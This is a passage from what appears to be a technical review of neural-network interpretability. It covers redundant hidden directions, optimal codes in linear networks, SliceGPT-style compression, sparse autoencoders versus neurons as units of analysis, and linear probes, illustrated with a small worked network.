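An eigenvector of G with eigenvalue zero is a direction along which the activation is zero on every input. The worked network has two of these: the direction of h4, and (1, −1, 0, 0), because h1 always equals h2. Changing the output weights along these directions does not change the outputs on the data, so the weights can be any vector of the form (2 − s, s, 1, t). The calculation for unread directions uses the gradients of the output with respect to the units instead of the activations. Here the gradient is always (2, 0, 1, 4), so moving the hidden state at right angles to it does not change y.

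In a nonlinear network, a gradient of zero is weaker evidence, because it describes only very small changes. A ReLU unit that is off on every input has a gradient of zero, but a large enough push can switch it on.

Training can make dormant pathways like the one through h4 less likely. Many training methods use weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that don't improve performance. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this pushes the weights that read unvarying directions towards zero, so if a new input activates such a direction, that activation will have little effect. This is only a tendency, so one has to inspect the weights to know whether it holds for a particular direction.

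The worked network can shrink further, to a single hidden unit z = 2a + b with an output weight of 1. An outside reader can still recover both a and b from z, since z takes a different value for each of the four inputs. But no part of this hidden layer carries a alone, so no patch can change a while keeping b fixed. The smallest network that reproduces a behaviour may therefore lack representations that the original network used.

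### All the optimal codes of a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every hidden code that an optimal network can have, for networks simple enough to allow it. Their network computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

with no nonlinear function, and its hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of its input and output layers. Training minimises the mean squared error. The weights are optimal whenever W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx, where Σxx is the average of xxᵀ over the training data and Σyx is the average of yxᵀ. This equation constrains the product of the two matrices and leaves a great deal of freedom in each.

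Braun and colleagues split the input space into three sets of directions. Relevant directions vary in the training data and affect the best prediction, irrelevant directions vary without affecting it, and unobserved directions never occur in the data. In the worked network, with all four inputs equally common, the relevant direction is (2, 1) because the output depends only on 2a + b. The perpendicular direction, (1, −2), is irrelevant. A third input that was zero in every training example would add an unobserved direction.

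Every optimal first layer then has the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ.

The columns of V are the relevant directions, and the diagonal matrix S sets how strongly each one affects the output. Q can be any matrix with independent columns. Pᵢ and Pᵤ pick out the irrelevant and unobserved parts of the input, and Γ₁ and Γ₂, which are nearly arbitrary, send those parts into the hidden layer. The output weights undo Q and cancel any irrelevant input that overlaps with the relevant part. The only restriction on Γ₁ is that it must allow this cancellation.

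Braun and colleagues distinguish four overlapping families within this set. X is the matrix of all training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Family | What it minimises besides the training error | Similarities between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | the overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
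| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the data |

The last column refers to the matrix HᵀH, where H contains the hidden states for all training inputs. Its entries are the dot products between pairs of hidden states, and neuroscientists often use such matrices to compare brains with networks. For general and least-squares solutions,

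H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX.

Q can stretch the relevant directions by any amount, and Γ₁ can add almost any pattern of irrelevant input on top. Minimising the overall map doesn't remove this freedom, because it only concerns the product W₂W₁. For minimum weight-norm solutions, the hidden states are H = R√S VᵀX, where R has perpendicular columns of length 1. Then RᵀR is the identity, so R cancels out:

HᵀH = XᵀVSVᵀX.

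The data determine everything on the right-hand side. Two such networks can differ by a rotation or reflection of their hidden states, but the similarities between those states are the same in both. This is also true of minimum representation-norm solutions, although the formula is different.

To show how much freedom the first two families have, Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network learns each item's place in a hierarchy. They found optimal weights that make the items' hidden states form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points. The network solves the task perfectly, and its similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of that structure reflects the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar hidden states. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities also reflect the statistics of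 the inputs.

The worked network shows the same contrast. The squared distance between its hidden states for (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) is 12, and no pair of inputs is further apart. A minimum weight-norm network with four hidden units puts all its hidden states on one line, at positions of about 0.67(2a + b). The same two inputs are neighbours there, and no pair is closer together. It would be hard to tell from the two similarity matrices that the networks compute the same function.

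### What noise in the weights rules out

Trained networks often have codes that resemble the structure of their task, even though optimal networks can have almost any code. Braun and colleagues tested whether three possible advantages could explain this resemblance: low error on new data, robustness to noise in the inputs, and robustness to noise in the weights. Only robustness to noise in the weights singles out solutions with a fixed similarity matrix.

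The error on new data depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, so the hidden layer can take any form that gives the right product. The effect of input noise also depends only on this map. If each input receives independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared error rises by σ²(2² + 1²) = 5σ² in the example network and in any other network that computes 2a + b.

Noise in the weights depends on how the network computes the function. Suppose we add independent noise of variance σ² to every weight of the worked network, including the zeros. For small σ, the expected squared error rises by about

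σ²(‖h‖² + ‖x‖²‖w‖²) = σ²(3 + 2 · 21) = 45σ²,

where w is the list of output weights. The unit h4 accounts for 32σ² of this. Noise in its incoming weights makes it vary, and its output weight of 4 multiplies the variation. h2 adds σ², because noise in its output weight lets its copy of a through. So noise in the weights makes unvarying directions vary and unread directions readable, and both changes cost accuracy. For the minimum weight-norm network, the total is only about 6.7σ².

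Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to noise are exactly the minimum representation-norm solutions, provided the noise is scaled to the size of the data and the number of outputs.

They also ran simulations with nonlinear networks, for which no full description of the optimal weights exists. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its hidden states for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image, but the scores behind each prediction could change, so this example preserves less than the linear one.

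In a separate test, they changed ReLU networks in ways that preserve the output exactly. They rescaled units, added units with an output weight of zero (like h2), and duplicated units while halving the output weights of both copies, as in the (1, 1, 1, 4) version of the worked network. They also changed how the first layer responded to input directions that never occurred in training. Without noise, none of these changes increased the test error. Noise in the inputs increased the error only in networks with new responses to unobserved directions. Noise in the weights increased it in the others, although less in those with duplicated units, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

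The elephants show that such representations are possible, but not that training usually produces them. Weight decay favours small weights, and gradient descent from small starting weights tends to have a similar effect, so trained networks may often be close to the constrained families. But researchers have to check this before they can treat similar representations as evidence of similar computation. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to measure how well one network's hidden layer predicted another's, the score depended mainly on which families the two networks belonged to, and less on whether they computed the same function.

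### Rotating and deleting in transformers

The residual stream of a real transformer has few directions that never vary at all, but it has many along which activations vary very little. SliceGPT, the 2024 compression method that introduced the whole-stream rotation, removes these directions in three steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of text, record the stream between blocks, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to rank directions by how much the activations vary along them.
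2. Rotate the stream so that these directions become its coordinates. Each block gets its own rotation, because the signals in different blocks do not line up.
3. Delete the coordinates that vary least, together with the parts of the weight matrices that read or write them.

The second step preserves the output exactly, apart from rounding, and the third preserves it only approximately. The rotation is essential. When Ashkboos and colleagues deleted the columns with the smallest norm without rotating first, perplexity rose into the thousands after a few deletions.

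With rotation, deleting 25% of the stream's dimensions raised Llama-2 70B's perplexity from 3.32 to 4.60. The model kept 96% of its average accuracy on a set of standard tasks, or 99% after brief fine-tuning. A smaller model, Phi-2, kept 87%, or 90% after fine-tuning. The share of parameters removed is somewhat smaller than the share of dimensions, partly because the method adds matrices to convert between the blocks' rotations. Deleting 30% of the dimensions left Llama-2 70B with about 51.6 billion parameters.

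*IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole rotated model and sets the number of coordinates to use when the model runs. It calculates the rotations from activations recorded at several widths, and adjusts some attention weights so that the narrower versions better match the full model. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Rotated, nothing deleted | IrekoGPT, 10% deleted | IrekoGPT, 30% deleted | SliceGPT, 30% deleted |
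|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.47 | 6.07 | 8.80 | 8.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 6.25 | 8.27 | 18.91 | 19.41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 9.76 | 12.83 | 20.41 | 23.31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 16.74 | 18.82 | 26.68 | 23.39 |

Rotation alone changes almost nothing, but deleting even 10% of the dimensions raises perplexity. The increase varies greatly between models. Deleting 30% multiplies perplexity by 1.6 in Llama-2-7B and by 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. The sample text for the rotations came from the same collection as the test text, so perplexity could rise more on other kinds of text.

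Such a table can miscount the dimensions that each model uses, partly because PCA ranks directions by how much they vary, regardless of how strongly later layers read them. Suppose h4 took the values ±0.1 independently of the other units. PCA would rank it well below a and b, but deleting it would change the output by 0.4. If h2 held an unrelated variable of size 1, PCA would keep it, although nothing reads it.

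The damage also depends on where the deletion happens. Deleting a direction from the residual stream removes it for all later layers, and the errors build up along the residual connections. *IntraSlice* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies PCA inside the attention and MLP layers and leaves the width of the stream unchanged. At 30% compression of Llama-3-8B, average accuracy on seven tasks falls from 70.0% to 60.7% with IntraSlice and to 41.4% with SliceGPT. Because two methods can damage the same model so differently, the drop in accuracy from one method does not measure how many dimensions the model needs.

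### Average accuracy and rare inputs

An approximate method can also remove a hidden dimension that matters a great deal on a few inputs. Suppose that h4 is 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the others. Its average square is 0.0001, so PCA would delete it early. The average squared error would rise by only 0.0016, but the output on the rare input would be wrong by 4. A researcher who calibrated the compression on a few hundred examples would probably never see that input.

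In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models with seven methods, including pruning (setting weights to zero) and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). The models tended to lose capital cities that appear less often alongside their country in a large text collection before they lost more common ones. The rank correlation between frequency and survival was positive in all eight models, with a median of 0.42. The correlation was only 0.08 when the answer was a code supplied in the prompt, which the model didn't have to recall. Random damage produced nearly the same order of losses as pruning, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on what a particular method removes. The study tested only short answers and did not include rotate-and-delete methods.

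A multiple-choice score can also hide a loss that users would notice. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used questions that the original model could answer both directly and from a list of options. After heavy pruning, models often failed to produce the answer themselves but still picked it from the list. The information had survived in some form, but the models failed to use it when answering directly.

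A compressed model can also compute the right answer differently from the original. Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, warns that pruning may remove the components responsible for a behaviour while redundant computation compensates, much as h1 can take over from h2 in the (1, 1, 1, 4) version of the worked network. Equal accuracy before and after compression is therefore weak evidence about what the original model used.

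A finer check is to count how often the model's most likely next token changes. Felicio (2026) did this in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, always giving the original and the copy the same preceding text. Reports on compression usually give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For small changes, the share of changed tokens grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, so a small divergence can be misleadingly reassuring. An average KL divergence of 0.01 can mean that about 1.3% to 5.7% of the most likely tokens change, depending on the model and the text. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, is easier to interpret because the share of changed tokens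 was typically about 1.05 times its value.

### Nearly equal outputs, different representations

Even if a second model's output probabilities are extremely close to those of the first, its representations can be very different. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, proved this for models that end in a softmax. Such a model turns an input x into a final hidden state f(x), compares it with a vector g(y) for each possible output y, and assigns probabilities

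p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Most language models and many image classifiers have this form.

Earlier work had shown that if two models give exactly equal probabilities, their final hidden states are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, provided that a diversity condition holds. The condition is that the hidden states span the whole space, and that the differences between the output vectors do too. In other words, every direction in the final layer must vary and be read by the output. This is possible only if there are more outputs than hidden dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and one or two thousand dimensions. The worked network meets neither part of the condition, because its hidden states span only two of its four dimensions and its output reads only one.

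Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can have nearly equal output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, without having nearly linearly related representations. Their proof starts with a model whose hidden states form a cluster around the vector of each correct output. A second model has the same clusters, but some of them have swapped places, along with their output vectors. Making the output vectors longer makes both models more confident in the correct answer. All the other probabilities shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence, although the hidden states do not move. In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew from length 3 to length 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

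The two models differ in the probabilities they give to unlikely answers. Both may give "cat" a probability close to 1 for the same photo, but one ranks "dog" second and the other ranks "lorry" second. The KL divergence gives these tiny probabilities very little weight, even though they reflect how the clusters are arranged.

The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist, but it doesn't show how often training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final states, and found two with almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but with some clusters in different places and a canonical correlation of 0.55. This example shows that models can perform about equally well with different representations, but it doesn't confirm the theorem in practice, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small. In experiments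 on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. The theorem concerns only the final hidden state, and there is no comparable theory for earlier layers.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a different measure of closeness, the average squared distance between the models' logits, which are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If this distance is small enough, the final hidden states must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence also implies this when every probability is at least some value τ, but the bound on the squared logit distance is then the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

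The difference matters in practice for distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. In one experiment, the teacher classified pictures of birds, and a linear probe on the teacher's final hidden state could recover attributes such as the colour of a bird's crest. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence classified the birds well, but probes on their hidden states recovered the attributes at little better than chance. For students trained to match the teacher's logits with an absolute-error loss, the probes came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's probe score.

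## Neurons, sparse features and other ways to divide the same activations

Suppose we know a network's weights and activations exactly. We still have to choose how to divide each activation into parts. When a and b are both +1, the worked network's hidden state is (1, 1, 1, 0). We can write this as a sum over individual units,

(1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0),

or as one part for a and one part for b,

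(1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0),

or as a single part, (1, 1, 1, 0), that means "a and b are both +1". The sums are equally correct, but they give a causal test different things to act on. Swapping h1 alone is a different experiment from swapping the whole part for a.

### Three kinds of unit and three standards

The simplest choice is the single neuron, which in this debate means a hidden unit of an MLP. The nonlinear function makes these units a privileged basis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) write that a neuron affects the rest of the model by adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Choosing neurons as units assumes that the quantities the network works with correspond to individual neurons.

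Many researchers came to doubt this because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation for polysemanticity. Neurons also look polysemantic if there are few features but their directions don't line up with the neurons, as in the version of the worked network whose hidden state is (a + b, a − b).

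A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, which need not line up with neurons and can far outnumber the dimensions of the activation space. Using these directions as units assumes that each activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them, with no negative weights.

The third choice, a whole subspace, assumes the least because it specifies which dimensions belong together without choosing axes among them. The plane spanned by h1 and h2, for example, stays the same however we rotate the axes within it. But a subspace can be too big to be informative, since we can learn that a 500-dimensional subspace matters without learning what is in it.

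We might prefer one unit to another because a short description predicts when it is active, because separate runs of the same method find it again, or because later computation uses it. The first two don't imply the third. In the worked network, h2 is perfectly described as "the value of a" and appears every time the units are listed, but the network doesn't use it to compute the output.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

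For an activation x, an SAE computes a list of strengths f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The function σ keeps the strengths from being negative. Each column of W_d is a direction of length 1 in the dictionary, b_d is a constant, and a feature is a direction together with its strength. In the form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give, training minimises

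‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S penalises activations that need many features. (Some designs add a term that revives features which never activate.) A common choice for S is the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 penalty. TopK SAEs instead keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

The sparsity penalty determines which features the SAE uses. Suppose x has a component of size z along one direction, at right angles to the rest. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best feature strength f minimises (z − f)² + λf. This gives f = z − λ/2, or zero if z is smaller than λ/2. A larger λ therefore removes more of the weak features and understates the strong ones by more.

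Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE learns. In the worked network, an SAE with two directions can reproduce all four hidden states by taking (−1, −1, −1, 0) as its constant, then moving along (1, 1, 0, 0) if a is +1 and along (0, 0, 1, 0) if b is +1. Its two features are then a and b. With four directions, it could have one for each value of a and one for each value of b. Two features would be active on each input, with a total strength of √2 + 1, or about 2.41. It could instead have one direction for each of the four inputs, which reproduces the hidden states just as well with one active feature of strength √3, or about 1.73. The penalty is lower for this last dictionary, in which no feature represents a or b alone.

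Leask and colleagues make the same point with colours and shapes. If there are three of each, a small SAE might learn six features and use two at a time. A larger one can learn nine features, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time.

With three directions, there are ties, so the random seed can decide the result. The SAE can take any of the four hidden states as its constant and use one direction to reach each of the others. The penalty is the same in all four cases. Two of the possible dictionaries are:

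| Constant | Directions (before scaling to length 1) |
|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (−1, −1, 1, 0) |

The two dictionaries share only the direction (0, 0, 1, 0). No other direction has a cosine above 0.58 with any direction in the other dictionary, although both dictionaries span the same plane. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute seed dependence in real SAEs to the many local optima of the loss where training can end up.

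### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find canonical units, which Leask and colleagues define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to split further). To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 directions, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a feature reduces the smaller SAE's error, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE was missing. Adding a feature tended to reduce the error when its cosine with every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. For example, the SAE with 1,536 directions had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the closest directions in the smallest SAE had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. Adding more similar features usually increased the error, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information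 twice.

One experiment tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a larger dictionary. The second SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four others. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When a language model saw only the descriptions of the parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts are clearly related to the original features but only partly reconstruct them, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The experiment is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are composite, but weaker evidence that the parts are more fundamental.

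### One network, many seeds

Paulo and Belrose used the same network and the same data in the same order, and changed only the SAE's random starting weights. The differences they found therefore can't be explained by a rotation between networks, like the one that let McCann transfer an SAE from one training run to another.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared two SAEs by pairing their features to maximize the average cosine similarity. It counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of features were shared between two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M, and 30% between SAEs with about 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features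 appeared in none of the other eight.

Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds, while longer training increased it. Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the description predicted the feature's activity. An SAE can therefore miss intelligible features because of its seed.

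A larger study found more overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 directions, on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to a given feature. This is not directly comparable with the 42% above, because the dictionaries were smaller, the activations came from a different part of the model, and only the decoder vectors had to match.

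Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The proportions of stable and unstable features depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity. JumpReLU, in the last row, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
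| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. However, JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features, so better reproducibility does not always require worse reconstruction. Longer training also reduces the share of unstable features, but in the main TopK setting it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

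The unstable features reproduce better as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues found the directions along which one SAE's unstable features varied most, and these directions accurately approximated the unstable features in other SAEs. Similarly, most directions in the three-direction dictionaries above don't match, but the dictionaries span the same plane. The overlap alone is not very impressive, because the subspaces are large. Their effective dimension is about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance.

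A synthetic experiment gives clearer evidence for the mechanism. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and put 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs trained on sums of these features recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the directions in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently from run to run. This shows that crowding in a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, though unstable features in real models may have other causes.

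Stability can also expose a failure that descriptions miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically written descriptions could still score highly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including probes and SAEs, can give plausible explanations of random networks. It compares such results to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a unit reflects anything the network learned.

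### The renewed case for neurons

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

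The essay also revisits the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Because this argument is about use, it is more telling than how odd the neurons look.

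For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many jobs that seemed unrelated had a shared history. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on which weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

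The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions more objectively. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, will usually stand out from random text. In a harder test, the agents wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

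Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the neuron's activity by role into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron can therefore perform one operation even when the texts it responds to look unrelated.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons output. They did the work in Anthropic's fellows programme and published it in November. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't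 mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap tested their account by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They found that:

- a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled;
- its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers;
- making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

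The first result counts cases where the two concepts appear together, so a neuron could still add one concept in one text and a different concept in another. The second result makes sense because all layers must use the same coordinates for the residual stream.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used neurons as practical tools. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results show that neurons are convenient for studying and changing a model's behaviour, but not that a model stores each concept in one neuron, since an added vector can also act through a pathway that is normally inactive.

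### How far the neuron results reach

The finding about facts limits how much researchers can explain by studying a single neuron. If many neurons contribute to an answer, explaining how the model recalls the fact requires describing all of them, even though each may have a clear description. Because of this redundancy, researchers can also miss a neuron's contribution when they switch off only that neuron.

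Results may also depend on the text that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used to get its results. The author lists kinds of text that may give different results, including gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. In the worked network, for example, a description of h4 based on normal inputs would be "always zero", which is accurate but omits its output weight of 4. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the methods work on those labs' unpublished architectures. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but testing models of different sizes doesn't establish whether the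 methods work on different architectures.

Researchers also disagree about sparsity, meaning how few neurons matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues' model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of models without experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Large models are sparse in relative terms, but a complete account of one prediction could still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

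The 92.2% figure also leaves out an MLP in Goodfire's model that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. The router may also make neurons look more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. It is not yet clear whether this applies to the model Goodfire tested.

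The case for neurons depends on the network, and it is weaker in older ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components captured the network's function more completely than neurons did and were easier to interpret. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that older architectures produced messier neurons.

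### Which units later computation reads

Most of the evidence so far concerns description or stability. Neurons have an advantage in stability because two researchers studying the same network will list the same neurons, without needing a second model to find them. But another training run might not produce the same neurons, and later layers might not use them one at a time.

Some experiments test the effect on later computation. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction and left out either stable (reproducible) or unstable features. Because unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing them still changed the model's next-token loss only modestly, while removing stable features raised it much more. In this model, the stable features matter most to the output. But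 the unstable features may matter on rare inputs, because they tend to respond to infrequent patterns such as particular word fragments.

Tigges and colleagues tested more directly whether a neuron's description accounts for its effect on the network. They switched a neuron off, then replaced its activations with values that a model predicted from the description alone. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The description therefore captures much of what the rest of the network uses from the neuron, which a high detection score would not show.

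Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, offer evidence that the axes within a subspace matter, even if subspaces reproduce better than individual features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features, removed different combinations of them, and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They then calculated how much of the variation they could explain by adding up each feature's separate effect. For comparison, they rotated the 16 contributions within the same subspace while keeping their total unchanged.

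In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the SAE's features left less variation unexplained than the rotated ones. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained variation was about 2% for the original features and 12% for the rotated ones. The later layers therefore respond more simply to changes along the SAE's axes than along arbitrary axes in the same subspace. This is a reason to prefer SAE features to random directions, but the comparison doesn't include neurons or a dictionary trained from another seed, either of which might do as well. The test also needs the later layers to be nonlinear. In the worked network, the output is a weighted sum, so the effects add up perfectly whichever axes we choose.

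## Reading information out and removing it

Whichever units they choose, researchers can find out what information the units carry by training probes to read variables out of the activations. To find out whether the network needs that information, they remove something from the activations and see what the network can no longer do. A variable can be easy to read and still matter little to the output, but removal has problems too.

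### What a probe measures

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, saves the activations from one place, and fits a small model that predicts the labels from them. The network itself stays frozen. A linear probe for a label with several classes computes

p = softmax(Ah + c),

and training adjusts only A and c. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. This figure needs a baseline. When Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT, an early transformer, their probe for named entities such as people and places labelled 93.5% of words correctly. Always giving the most common label would have scored 86.1%.

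The probe's accuracy measures how well this kind of probe can recover the variable from this place in the network, on inputs like these. It doesn't measure anything about the later layers, because the probe doesn't involve them.

In the worked network, the hidden state is (a, a, b, 0) and the output weights are (2, 0, 1, 4). A probe can recover the value of a equally well from h1 or h2 alone. If a linear probe takes all four units as input, its weights on h1 and h2 only have to add up to 1. The smallest weights that work are (½, ½, 0, 0), so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights gives h1 and h2 equal weight, even though the output uses h1 and not h2.

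A probe can also compute something that the network doesn't. A linear probe can get the sign of the product ab right on at most three of the four inputs, but a probe with its own hidden layer can get all four right, even though the network never multiplies a by b.

### Controls for probes

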